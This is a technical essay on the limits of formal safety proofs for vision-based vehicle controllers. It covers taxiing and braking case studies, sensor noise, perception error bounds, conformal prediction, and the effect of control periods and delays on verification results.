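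A better picture also does not guarantee the right braking command, as the MountainCar results of Geng and colleagues showed. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system and that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They also state that they trained and tested the models only on simulated frames, and they name training on real camera images as a next step. For the colour proofs, they used a simpler perception network than the one in the original problem.

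So far, only one quantity has a physical meaning. The taxiing and grey braking models have no physical latent variable, so their ranges are no easier to interpret than those of the older generators.

### Conditions that change at every step

In each training run the sun stayed at one height, but in the proof its height can change at every step, even from the horizon to directly overhead and back within a tenth of a second. This is conservative, like the flickering taxiway edge in the taxiing proof, because the proof also covers a steady sun. It covers the real sun only if the modelled range includes the sun's actual height and the generated images are correct at each height.

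Some abrupt changes are also realistic. A car that drives under a bridge goes straight from bright light to shade. A proof that fixes the light for a whole run would not cover this, but a proof that lets the light change freely would, if the surrogate includes both bright light and shade.

The drawback is that the verifier may fail to prove a safe cell safe. Suppose the network overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 3 metres when the car is far away and the sun is low, and by 3 metres when the car is close and the sun is high. Only one of these errors occurs in any real braking run, but both can occur in the modelled run, so the verifier may report a collision that could not happen in reality.

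An engineer can recover some of this precision by splitting the sun's range into 10° bands and running a separate proof for each. The sun rises or falls by at most 15° per hour, or about 0.05° during the 12 seconds of the braking problem. If neighbouring bands overlap by 0.1°, the sun stays within at least one band throughout any run. The nine proofs together then cover every height from 0° to 90°, and none has to allow for the sun jumping from the horizon to overhead. However, the proofs no longer cover the bridge, which would need its own latent variable.

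### What a box of conditions leaves out

Written out in full, the box for the colour braking model is

Ξ = [0°, 90°] × {one town} × {one weather setting} × {one kind of obstacle} × …

where the first factor is the height of the sun. Every condition without a latent variable still has a factor, but that factor contains only what the training images happened to show. The range of the sun looks generous until one reads the rest of the line. Even for the sun, the box excludes night, when the sun is below the horizon, and it does not vary the sun's compass direction. Glare depends on that direction, because a low sun dazzles a camera that faces it and lights the scene well for a camera that faces away.

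Engineers could add more quantities, such as compass direction, rain, road wetness and the wear of the markings, but the network would also have to be able to render their effects. The way the model uses latent variables suits changes that affect the whole picture, such as dimming. It can make a pattern fade in or out, but it has no natural way to move a shadow or a reflection across the road, and a moving shadow caused TaxiNet's errors in the afternoon. Wet roads reflect whatever stands beside them, so a single number for wetness would not determine the picture.

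Unexpected objects are even harder to model. An engineer could represent the position and size of a suitcase on the taxiway as latent variables, but the suitcase also has a shape, a colour and a texture, and the next object might be a hose or a dog. No short list of numbers covers all of these, so a box of conditions describes the weather better than it describes the contents of the scene.

### Approved operating conditions

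Developers can reply that they do not intend to operate the vehicle in every condition. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), this domain typically restricts the environment, the area and the time of day. If an airport allows an automatic taxiing system only on one stretch of one dry runway in daylight, the proof does not have to cover rain or night.

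The reply is legitimate, and it is enough for some conditions. A clock, a weather station and a satellite receiver can check the time, the rain and the aircraft's position without the camera. Taxiing aircraft also move slowly and can stop when a condition no longer holds. The reply is weaker for a car on a public road, where rain or low sun can arrive in the middle of a bend.

Before relying on the restriction, developers have to show that the vehicle recognises when it leaves the approved conditions and responds safely. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) splits this into the claims that the system classifies the current conditions correctly, recognises when they are no longer permissible, and then carries out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the manoeuvre has to work even if glare has just made the camera useless.

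Recognition can fail in practice. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating FSD, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, in about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system had not detected common conditions that impair the cameras' view and had not given drivers enough time to react, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). Tesla says it has since updated its cameras and software. A neural network could learn to recognise unfamiliar images, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves such detectors out of its method because they would need their own training, assurance and approved operating conditions.

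A second requirement, which receives less attention, is that everything inside the approved conditions must also lie inside the Ξ of the proof. Otherwise the vehicle can meet a situation the proof does not cover without breaking any rule. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a learned model of the approved conditions only approximates them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based landing, adds that the limits engineers set for the whole system do not always match the limits that matter for the network's data.

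The taxiing studies show this mismatch clearly. The aircraft's shadow caused errors in TaxiNet at 2 p.m. on a clear day, conditions that an apparently cautious airport rule of "daylight, no rain, no cloud" would allow. The side marking caused errors in the other network in the morning but not at night. A monitor that checked the time and the weather would have raised no alarm in either case. Engineers who know about the shadow can forbid clear afternoons or add the shadow to the surrogate, but Fremont and colleagues identified it only after thousands of simulated runs and a separate experiment.

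## Cameras and other sensors without noise

A surrogate could contain every scene in the approved operating conditions and still produce the wrong images, because no camera records a scene perfectly. The equation for the loop takes an optimistic shortcut by treating the image P(x(k), e(k)) as dependent only on the vehicle's state and its surroundings. Modelling a real camera requires a third input, giving P(x(k), e(k), n(k)), where n(k) is whatever the camera itself adds or loses at step k.

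### Disturbances in the camera and changes in the scene

| Disturbance | What happens | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Each pixel's brightness varies at random, because of the nature of light and errors in the electronics | One image |
| Motion blur | The scene shifts across the sensor while the shutter is open | As long as the vehicle moves fast or shakes |
| Exposure change | The camera adjusts its shutter time or amplification, which brightens or darkens the whole picture | A few images |
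| Lens dirt | Mud, dust or water hides or smears part of the picture | Until something removes it |
| Miscalibration | The camera points in a slightly different direction from the one its software assumes | Until somebody recalibrates it |
| Dropped frame | An image never reaches the controller, which may reuse the previous one | One image or a short burst |

A change in the scene, such as rain or dusk, alters the light that reaches the lens, while the disturbances in the table alter how the camera records that light. Two cameras side by side would both record a skid mark, but mud on one lens would affect only that camera's picture. Some cases involve both, since a low sun is part of the scene but the streaks it causes in the picture form inside the lens.

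The distinction matters because restricting where and when a vehicle operates does little to protect its camera. An airport can keep an automatic taxiing system off wet runways, but dust settles on a lens in fine weather too. Dirt alone can make a controller fail, as the muddy windscreen did in the street tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues.

Other disturbances may do little harm. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's camera points one degree off, so that the network misreads every heading by one degree but still estimates the offset correctly. The control law then holds the aircraft 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 metres, from the centre line. The proof no longer applies as written, but the runway edge is still more than 9 metres away.

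### Where the assumption hides

Models often exclude noise implicitly, through their definitions. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, define the camera as a function that gives exactly one image for each state. They divide the image into objects, such as the two arms of a swinging robot, and calculate how each object turns or shifts as the state changes. The verifier considers many images only because it considers many states.

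Their method could describe a misaligned camera well if an engineer added the misalignment as another uncertain quantity, since a rotation needs only one number. They point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so limits on individual pixels would have to be uselessly loose to cover it.

In the braking example, the assumption lies in the range allowed for the image generator's four latent variables. Cai and colleagues list these variables as draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1), but their proof keeps each one between −0.01 and 0.01. A single draw falls in that range about 0.8% of the time, and all four do about four times in a billion. If the generator learned any variation due to the camera, the proof leaves out nearly all of it.

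The braking controller also receives the car's exact speed. Real speed sensors have errors, and braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car travels at 20 metres per second and the sensor reports 19, the controller will calculate a stopping distance of 22.8 metres under full braking, when the car needs 25.2. Estornell and colleagues mention that a verifier can treat speed as an extra pixel of the image. An engineer could then give speed a range of values, as for a noisy pixel.

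The taxiing example is less clear-cut, because the controller itself reduces each picture to 8 by 16 grey values, as it would on a real aircraft. Each value is the average of the 16 brightest of the 256 pixels in a block. Averaging 16 pixels cuts the spread of independent pixel noise to about a quarter, so this noise matters less here. But a sunlit speck of dust that covers only 16 pixels can determine the value of the whole block. The generator learned from simulator pictures, so its training did not cover such specks.

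### Small disturbances over many steps

Julian and colleagues studied how much disturbance their taxiing controller tolerates. They let each of the 128 pixels in the reduced image change by at most δ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For each image, a verification tool found the permitted changes that moved the steering furthest left and furthest right. They then used a search method called adaptive stress testing to look for a sequence of these changes that would take the simulated aircraft more than 10 metres from the centre line.

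| Largest change per pixel (δ) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | Aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the line |
| 0.027 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | Off the taxiway after 26 images |
| 0.035 | Off the taxiway after 21 images |
| 0.040 | Off the taxiway after 11 images |
| 0.035, best of 5,000 random changes per image | Aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the line |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture. The last row suggests that random pixel noise of this size poses little threat to this network, even when the search picks the most harmful of 5,000 samples every time. The failures occurred only with patterns that a tool had designed for the network. Mud and haze are not designed to fool the network, but they can change pixels by far more than 3%, and the study did not test them. The result for 0.027 does not prove safety either, because a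 search can miss a failure.

At 0.035, pushing the steering to one side throughout did not take the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway. The sequence that succeeded first turned the aircraft the other way, so that it crossed the centre line between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. When the researchers repeated the test from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed the line in such a gap.

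By contrast, the usual noise test on a single image shows only that if no pixel changes by more than δ, the output changes by less than some amount ε:

‖x̃‖∞ < δ ⇒ |f(x + x̃) − f(x)| < ε

Here x is the image, x̃ is the disturbance, f is the network and ‖x̃‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. The result does not show how large an ε the vehicle can tolerate. The control law used in the proof multiplies the offset by 0.74, so if noise always shifts the taxiing aircraft's steering angle by 2° to the same side, the aircraft settles 2/0.74, or 2.7 metres, from the line. With a multiplier of 0.2, the same shift would take the aircraft to the runway edge at 10 metres, even though the network would be just as robust.

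### Limiting how wrong the estimate can be

An engineer can bound the difference between the true state and the network's estimate instead of modelling the disturbed image. This treats mud, blur and fog alike, considering only how far each one shifts the estimate.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, replace the camera and network with a set of permitted estimates for each state:

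M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A·z* + b)‖ ≤ r }

Here z* is the true value of what the network estimates, such as the offset and heading, and z is a possible estimate. A and b correct for systematic errors, and r is the largest remaining error allowed. A, b and r can differ between regions of the state space. For example, if the network estimates only the offset and A = 0.9, b = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the estimate can be anywhere from 3.3 to 4.3 metres when the true offset is 4 metres.

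The researchers fit A and b to recorded estimates, but they do not choose r by looking at the errors. They first choose a set I of states that the vehicle should never leave. An optimisation program then finds the smallest error that could take the vehicle out of I in one step, and they set r just below it. By construction, any permitted estimate keeps the vehicle in I:

for every x in I and every z in M(x), D(x, g(z)) is in I

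where g is the control law and D the equations of motion. The proof therefore holds for any sequence of permitted errors, however they are related. What remains uncertain is whether the real estimates stay within the permitted sets.

Hsieh and colleagues measured how often the network's estimates fell inside the sets for a simulated electric car keeping to its lane and a simulated robot driving between rows of corn. In some conditions, more than 90% did, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. They warn against reading such a percentage as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because they sampled states and conditions evenly and a real vehicle does not encounter them evenly.

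Later work calls such a set a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) states its two conditions separately. Conformance means that the real estimate always lies in M(x), and correctness means that every estimate in M(x) keeps the vehicle in the safe set. Conformance is the assumption that this approach adds. If conformance holds, the image premise holds too, because the proof already covers every action that a real estimate can cause.

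Miao and colleagues reversed the idea to correct a car's perception as it drove in the CARLA simulator. From each estimate, a second network inferred a set of states the car might really be in, and the controller acted on the most dangerous one. They tested 54 combinations of road, weather and control method. The car was safe in all 54 when the controller used true values instead of the network's estimates. With the estimates alone, it was unsafe in 45, all in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe.

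In the other 12, the true state had been outside the inferred set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The simulated car also had a depth camera. The software knew the exact position and optics of the car's cameras, so the experiment did not include miscalibration.

### Error rates from test images

Engineers can also measure how often the network makes each kind of error and build those frequencies into the model. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, did this for Boeing's version of TaxiNet, using 11,108 images from Boeing. They divided the aircraft's offset into five classes and its heading into three. They then counted how often the network placed an image in each class, which gives a table called a confusion matrix. If N(s, s′) is the number of images with true class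 s that the network placed in class s′, the estimated probability of that reading is

α(s, s′) = N(s, s′) / Σ N(s, s″)

where the sum runs over all classes s″. For example, 7,035 images showed the aircraft pointing roughly straight ahead. The network read 4,748 of them correctly (67.5%), and in 2,139 (30.4%) it reported that the aircraft was pointing left.

The researchers combined these probabilities with a simple model of the aircraft to form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35° from the taxiway's direction.

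Păsăreanu and colleagues print the model in an extended version of the study, so readers can work through its first steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. It has a 27% probability of turning right in its first decision, mostly because the network may classify it as pointing left. If it does turn right, it has a 3.7% probability of turning right again, which takes it past the 35° limit. The probability of both turns is about 1%. The model is very coarse, with one wrong turn moving the aircraft into the next heading class, so this figure is a poor guide to the risk of a real aircraft.

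The method assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the network will encounter in use, and that these conditions never change. The researchers call the result an average-case analysis, as opposed to a worst-case one. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but this took too much computing to do beyond a horizon setting of 4.

The network never reported that the aircraft was pointing right in any of the 2,101 test images where it was pointing left, so the model sets the probability of this error to zero. If the true rate were 0.14%, a sample of that size would still contain no such error about one time in twenty.

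### Errors with a common cause

The printed model also draws a new error at every step, regardless of the previous ones. If a network misreads 1% of images and the errors are independent, the probability of misreading five particular images in a row is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. But if a patch of glare causes all five errors, the probability can be as high as 1%. It cannot be higher, because the first image alone has only a 1% chance of an error. Both cases have the same error rate, so a confusion matrix cannot tell them apart.

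The controller in the braking example receives 20 images per second, or 72,000 per hour. At an error rate of 1%, 720 of them are bad. If the bad images are scattered at random, each is almost always followed by a good one a twentieth of a second later, but if they all come in a row, the car drives for 36 seconds on bad estimates.

In the taxiing model, the most likely way for the aircraft to turn too far requires the network to report "left" twice. The network reports "left" for 30.4% of images when the aircraft is pointing straight ahead and for 10.7% when it is pointing right. If these errors were independent, they would coincide 3.3% of the time. If a common cause made them coincide as often as these rates allow, they would do so 10.7% of the time, and the probability of turning too far in the first two decisions would rise from about 1% to about 3%. The model also assumes that errors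 in offset and heading are independent, a simplification that Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge.

Assuming that errors are independent from one image to the next is reasonable for pixel noise but not for dirt or miscalibration. An engineer could add a variable to the model for whether the lens is dirty, but would then need recordings of whole journeys to estimate how long the dirt stays.

### Error bounds with a stated confidence

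Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can allow for errors with a common cause. It turns past errors into a limit that a new error will respect with a chosen probability. Suppose that engineers have measured N errors and sorted them from smallest to largest. The limit η is the error in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error is then at most η with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 measured errors and α = 5%, for example, η is the 95th smallest. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it does require the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could occur is equally likely.

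Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that successive images from one drive are not exchangeable. One remedy is to set a separate error limit for each of the drive's T steps, each with a failure probability of α/T. The probability of exceeding any limit is then at most α, even if the errors at different steps are related. But for α = 5% and 100 steps, each limit may fail only 0.05% of the time, and conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 recorded drives to give a finite limit.

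The researchers instead reduce each drive to its largest error, so it does not matter how errors within a drive are related, for example whether five bad images come in a row or are scattered. For α = 5%, 19 drives are enough to give a finite limit, though it may not be small.

Dividing the state space into regions and calculating a separate limit η_i on the perception error in each can give tighter limits. This suits a disturbance such as motion blur, which is worse at high speed, because the low-speed regions can keep a small limit. The failure probabilities α_i of the regions add up to α. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced the idea and tested it on MountainCar.

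An ordinary verifier can then compute reachable sets that allow any error up to η_i in region i. With probability at least 1 − α, the real vehicle stays inside these sets for the whole drive. On MountainCar with images and a small racing car with LiDAR, the sets were considerably smaller than those from a method whose error limits vary with time instead of state.

The guarantee applies to a randomly chosen drive, not to every possible drive. With α = 5%, the limits may fail in one drive out of twenty. Reducing this to one in a million would take at least 999,999 recorded drives. The recorded drives must also be independent and come from the same controller and range of conditions as the later drives the guarantee is applied to. A thousand drives recorded on one afternoon with a clean lens would not qualify, because they share the same weather and lens.

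*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to single images. A network predicts a set of possible states from each image, and the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. A program called a shield then permits only actions that it classifies as safe for every state in the set. If there is no such action, the vehicle is stuck.

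The experiment used a small simulated robot that followed a taxiway line. Of the 5,500 images, 15% were used to calibrate the sets. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but much more likely to get stuck. At 95%, it was more likely to complete its run than a robot whose shield relied on the network's single best guess. At 99.5%, the calibration formula depends on the fourth-largest of 825 scores, so a few unusual images can change the result considerably.

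A guarantee for each image also weakens over a run. If each set contains the true state with a probability of 99%, the probability that all 30 sets in a run do so is only guaranteed to be at least 70%, unless something is known about how the errors are related. Scarbro and colleagues prove no bound for whole runs with imperfect perception. They acknowledge that their calibration images do not match what the shielded robot encounters, because the shield changes where the robot goes. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but they have not tested whether this would establish the guarantee.

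## Fixed control periods and ignored delays

Even a controller that reads every image perfectly acts on old information, because the vehicle keeps moving while the computer processes the image. The taxiing and braking proofs ignore this delay by assuming that each command takes effect the instant the camera records the image it is based on. They also assume that images arrive at exactly regular intervals.

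### Period, delay and jitter

Four quantities describe the timing of a control loop.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Control period | Time between two successive decisions | 0.05 s (braking), 1 s (taxiing) |
| Computation delay | Time from recording an image to having a command ready | 0 |
| Actuator delay | Time from sending the command until the brakes or steering respond | 0 |
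| Jitter | Variation in any of these times from one cycle to the next | 0 |

The zeros come from the form of the update equation. Without disturbances, Akinwande and colleagues write one step as

s(k+1) = s(k) + ( F(s(k)) + B·u(k) )·δ

where F describes how the state changes without control, u(k) is the controller's action on the image of state s(k), B is the effect of that action, and δ is the length of the step. The action works from the first instant of the step to the last. Since δ is the only time in the equation, it has no place for a delay.

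If the control period is h and the two delays add up to τ, the vehicle at any moment follows a command computed from an image between τ and τ + h seconds old. In the models, the image is between 0 and h seconds old. On a real vehicle τ is never zero, so the timing premise of the transfer argument fails.

The neural network causes only part of the delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), a study of robot arms controlled by large neural networks, lists the other stages: forming the image, reading it out of the camera, preparing it, sending it to the computer, sending the result back, queueing the command and moving the arm. The robot's software cannot time the first and last stages from its own records, so the researchers pointed a camera at a time code on a screen and a marker on the arm, and compared the recording with the robot's log.

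A field test with a real vehicle shows how much delay the other stages can add. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) set a deadline of 1.2 seconds for DriveVA, a network that plans a vehicle's path. The network's computing time met the deadline, but the full delay had a median of 1.50 seconds over 622 plans and was never less than 1.40 seconds. Computing time alone therefore cannot show that a network is fast enough, although it can rule out one that is too slow. DriveVA is far larger than the networks in the proofs and plans paths for a separate controller to follow, so its delay is not a guide to theirs.

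### A braking car with a delay of 0.2 seconds

Take the modelled car at 20 metres per second with its brakes off, at the moment when it needs to brake fully. Without a delay, it stops after 25.2 metres. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which it slows at only 2.53 metres per second squared, it first covers

20 × 0.2 − ½ × 2.53 × 0.2² = 3.95 metres

and slows to 19.49 metres per second. It then needs another 23.96 metres to stop, or 27.9 in all. The delay has added 2.7 metres, which is more than four of the 0.6-metre cells in the verifier's grid. A delay of a single control period, 0.05 seconds, adds 0.68 metres, also more than one cell.

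These figures depend on the model's generous deceleration with the brakes off. A car that kept its full speed during the delay would need an extra 4 metres instead of 2.7.

The braking equations do contain a small safety margin, because at each step they move the car at the speed it had when the step began, although it is slowing down. Over a whole stop from 20 metres per second, this overstates the stopping distance by half a metre, which offsets a delay of less than 0.04 seconds.

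The delay matters most for starting states from which the car can only just stop. If the proof relies on full braking throughout and the modelled car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle, the delayed car hits it. A controller that normally brakes gently from far away has braking power in reserve. If it starts braking late, the car gets closer than planned, but the next images show this and the controller brakes harder.

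### The taxiing aircraft with the same delay

For the taxiing aircraft, the effect of a delay depends heavily on the units in the control law φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz, Corso and Strong, in *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, the code for an earlier course project with the same controller, give the offset in metres and the heading in degrees. Near the centre line, where the angles are small, the equations of motion with a delay τ become

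dp/dt = 0.087·θ(t)

dθ/dt = −0.74·p(t − τ) − 0.44·θ(t − τ)

The factor 0.087 is the sideways speed, in metres per second, for each degree of heading at a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second.

A delayed correction arrives when the aircraft has already moved closer to the line, so the aircraft turns too far and swings across. At one particular delay, the swings neither grow nor fade. Their frequency ω (in radians per second) then satisfies

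ω⁴ = 0.44²·ω² + (0.087 × 0.74)²

which gives ω = 0.46, or one full swing every 13.6 seconds. The delay that sustains them is

τ = arctan( 0.44ω / (0.087 × 0.74) ) / ω = 2.7 seconds.

Any longer delay makes the swings grow until the aircraft leaves the runway. This limit applies to a controller that updates the steering continuously. The taxiing controller holds each command for one second, which acts like about half a second of extra delay and lowers the limit to 2.2 seconds. If the angles had been in radians, the limit with continuous updates would have been 0.12 seconds, and a controller that decides once per second could not have kept the aircraft on the line.

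The limit is much lower near the runway edge, because the aircraft has little room left. Suppose it starts 9 metres from the line, pointing 10° outwards, with straight wheels and perfect estimates. Without a delay, the control law turns the wheels by 11°, and the aircraft gets no further than 9.4 metres from the line. The aircraft drifts another 0.87 metres outwards for every second that the first command is late, so a delay of 0.7 seconds takes it over the edge at 10 metres.

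A delay of 0.2 seconds adds only 17 centimetres to this drift, and the aircraft stays on the runway. But the delay still invalidates the proof, because after one second the real aircraft has been turning for only 0.8 seconds, so its heading can differ from the modelled one by about 2.2°, or almost five cells. The same omission invalidates both proofs but endangers the car far more than the aircraft, and neither proof could have revealed this difference because neither model contains a delay.

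*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation, where a camera-based controller that keeps a vehicle in its lane over a wireless link tolerated short delays but failed under longer ones. The researchers added artificial delays to the link and ran each of six conditions 30 times with the same surroundings and a deterministic controller, so only the delay could explain the differences. The vehicle strayed further from its lane as the images became older. Delaying the commands as well made it less stable and ended more runs early, and the harm grew more than proportionally with the delay.

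### Why a slower controller is easier to verify

The proofs do include the control period. Cai and colleagues found that their verifier could prove less about a controller that decides more often, even though such a controller should be safer because it can correct errors sooner.

They verified the same braking network at three control rates. The percentages in the third column are shares of all 10,000 cells. The last column shows how much the number of cells found unsafe in simulation rose compared with 20 decisions per second.

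| Decisions per second | Control period | Inconclusive cells | Rise in unsafe cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 s | 38.7% | – |
| 10 | 0.1 s | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 3.5% | 4.4% |

The verifier settled many more cells for the slower controllers, although they performed slightly worse. This is because the verifier rounds up to whole cells at every step, and a slower controller takes fewer steps to cover the same time.

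The cell for the farthest distance and the lowest speed shows how much error the rounding can add. The car is 59.4 to 60 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Even with its brakes off, it stops within 3 centimetres. In one step of 0.05 seconds, it moves at most 1.5 centimetres, but that is enough to reach the next cell, so the verifier marks that whole cell as reachable. The car also loses 0.13 metres per second of speed, but each speed cell spans 0.3 metres per second. The car may therefore still be in the lowest one, and the verifier again allows for every speed in that cell. The same thing happens at the next step.

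In the verifier's calculation, the car therefore advances one cell per step and never has to stop. Moving 0.6 metres every 0.05 seconds is 12 metres per second, so in the calculation the crawling car reaches an obstacle 60 metres away after about five seconds. When Cai and colleagues rounded after every step at 20 decisions per second, they could not prove any cell safe. They could prove 384 cells safe when they rounded after every second step, and 2,669 when they rounded after every third.

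At 5 decisions per second, the car loses 0.51 metres per second in one step, even with its brakes off. This is more than the height of a speed cell, so rounding can no longer restore all the lost speed, and the false advance ends.

Part of the rise in unsafe cells may come from the equations of motion rather than from worse control. Cai and colleagues do not state whether they lengthened the time step in these equations along with the control period. If they did, the equations overstate the stopping distance from 20 metres per second by 2 metres at 5 decisions per second, but by only half a metre at 20 decisions per second. Some cells would then count as unsafe at the slower rate even if the controller braked as well as it did at the faster one.

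### Verifying continuous control

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found the same effect for the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, and tried to avoid it by modelling a controller that updates the steering continuously. The table shows the share of the state space from which they found that the aircraft stays on the runway.

| Decisions per second | Share found safe |
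|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous (new method) | 84% |

An aircraft that decides 100 times per second moves sideways by at most 2.5 centimetres between decisions. This is a small fraction of a 17-centimetre cell, so the rounding error is much larger than the real motion. Deciding this often does not itself make the aircraft dangerous.

The new method makes the time between roundings independent of the control rate. For each cell, the researchers simulate short runs and draw a region around their start and end points, with a margin. Within the region, they replace the network with the straight-line formula that best fits its steering angles, plus a band wide enough to cover the differences they found. A standard tool for differential equations then computes which cells the aircraft can reach while it follows this formula. If the aircraft could leave the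 region on the way, the researchers enlarge the region and repeat the calculation.

The result is a proof only if the network's steering stays within the band everywhere in the region, not just at the sampled points. Two leading network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute this in around 80% of cells because they ran out of time or crashed, even though one had up to 12 hours per cell. The check is unusual because the permitted steering angle depends on the input, whereas the tools are designed for fixed limits.

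The band was correct in most of the remaining cells, but in a few the network exceeded it by around 5%. When the researchers widened all the bands by 10% and repeated the analysis, the share found safe fell only from 84% to 83%. The figure is therefore not very sensitive to small errors in the bands, but most of it depends on bands that nobody has verified. The results for fixed control rates use bounds from the same procedure, so they have the same weakness.

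Modelling control as continuous shortens the control period to zero but still ignores delay, because it assumes that each image affects the steering immediately. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real controllers run neither continuously nor at a perfectly fixed rate.

### What the number of proved cells rewards

Researchers often compare verification methods by the share of cells they settle. In these experiments, that share rises from 61.3% to 96.5% when the braking controller processes images a quarter as often. A team could therefore raise its score by running the controller less often, without improving the controller or the verifier.

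Lowering the control rate is legitimate if the vehicle also runs at the lower rate. The proof then describes the deployed system, and knowing which cells are unsafe may justify the small increase in their number. A safety proof for 5 decisions per second does not apply to a vehicle that makes 20, because its commands change at times the model does not allow.

The loss of performance can also be much larger than it was for the braking network. *Beyond Planning* (2026) tested a driving controller in simulation with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and varied how often its perception network processed an image. When a fast secondary process kept adjusting the command between images, the driving score hardly changed. When the controller held each command until the next image, the score collapsed at 5 images per second. Stopping in a straight line behind a parked car is less sensitive to slow updates,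 so the braking results do not justify slowing down a controller that steers.

Better verifiers reduce the incentive to slow the controller. Akinwande and colleagues settled the grey braking problem at the original 20 decisions per second, using 1,043 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. About 1,030 of those hours went on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left open. They note that the earlier results for the colour version covered only a simpler variant with 10 decisions per second. Their own analysis of the colour version has settled over 80% of the cells at 20 decisions per second, though with the simpler perception network.

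### A proof for one timing does not cover another

Proving safety for the longest possible delay or control period does not guarantee safety for shorter ones, as an example from a yearly comparison of verification tools shows. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how five tools performed on 12 control problems in which a neural network receives the state directly, without a camera.

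In one problem, a network has to push a pendulum towards the upright position from a starting angle of up to 1.175 radians. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start. Four tools proved that the network succeeds when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fifth tool, immrax, can only analyse continuous control, under which the same network fails. In a simulation from the most difficult start, the pendulum does not get below 1 radian by 0.5 seconds.

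The slower version meets the requirement and the faster one does not, probably because the network succeeds only narrowly. While the pendulum is rising, a command that is 0.05 seconds old was computed from a larger angle, so it may push slightly harder than a fresh one. Since a shorter delay can make a controller fail, a proof for a delay of exactly 0.2 seconds does not cover a vehicle whose delay varies between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds.

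Engineers can remove much of this variation in software by holding every command until exactly 0.2 seconds after the camera recorded the image. The vehicle then always has the longest delay, but a proof for that one delay applies as long as no command takes more than 0.2 seconds.

The standard test problems give tool builders little reason to deal with delay. Of the 12 in the comparison, 11 specify only how often the controller acts. The twelfth, CartPole, lists a controller "latency" of 0.02 seconds but no separate control period, so "latency" may just mean the period.

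### Adding pending commands to the state

A model with a delay has to keep track of commands that the controller has computed but the vehicle has not yet carried out. If the delay lasts m control periods, engineers can add m variables, q₁ to q_m, to the state. Each one holds a pending command, and at every step the commands move up one place:

x(k+1) = D( x(k), q₁(k) )

q₁(k+1) = q₂(k), …, q_m(k+1) = C( P( x(k), e(k) ) )

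The vehicle carries out the oldest command, q₁, while the newest joins the end of the queue. The extended state again determines the next state, so existing verifiers can in principle handle it without new theory. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) similarly adds the current command to the state, as a variable that stays constant until the next decision, to compute how a system moves between decisions. In that model, each command still takes effect at the moment of measurement, but the same kind of variable could hold a delayed command.

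Modelling the delay takes much more computation because every pending command adds a dimension to the grid. For the braking car, a delay of 0.2 seconds is four control periods, so the state grows from two variables to six. With 100 intervals for each variable, the grid has a trillion cells instead of 10,000. Extending the model of the taxiing aircraft takes much less computation. Its control period is one second, so a delay of up to one second adds only one pending command, and three variables with 128 intervals each give 2.1 million cells.

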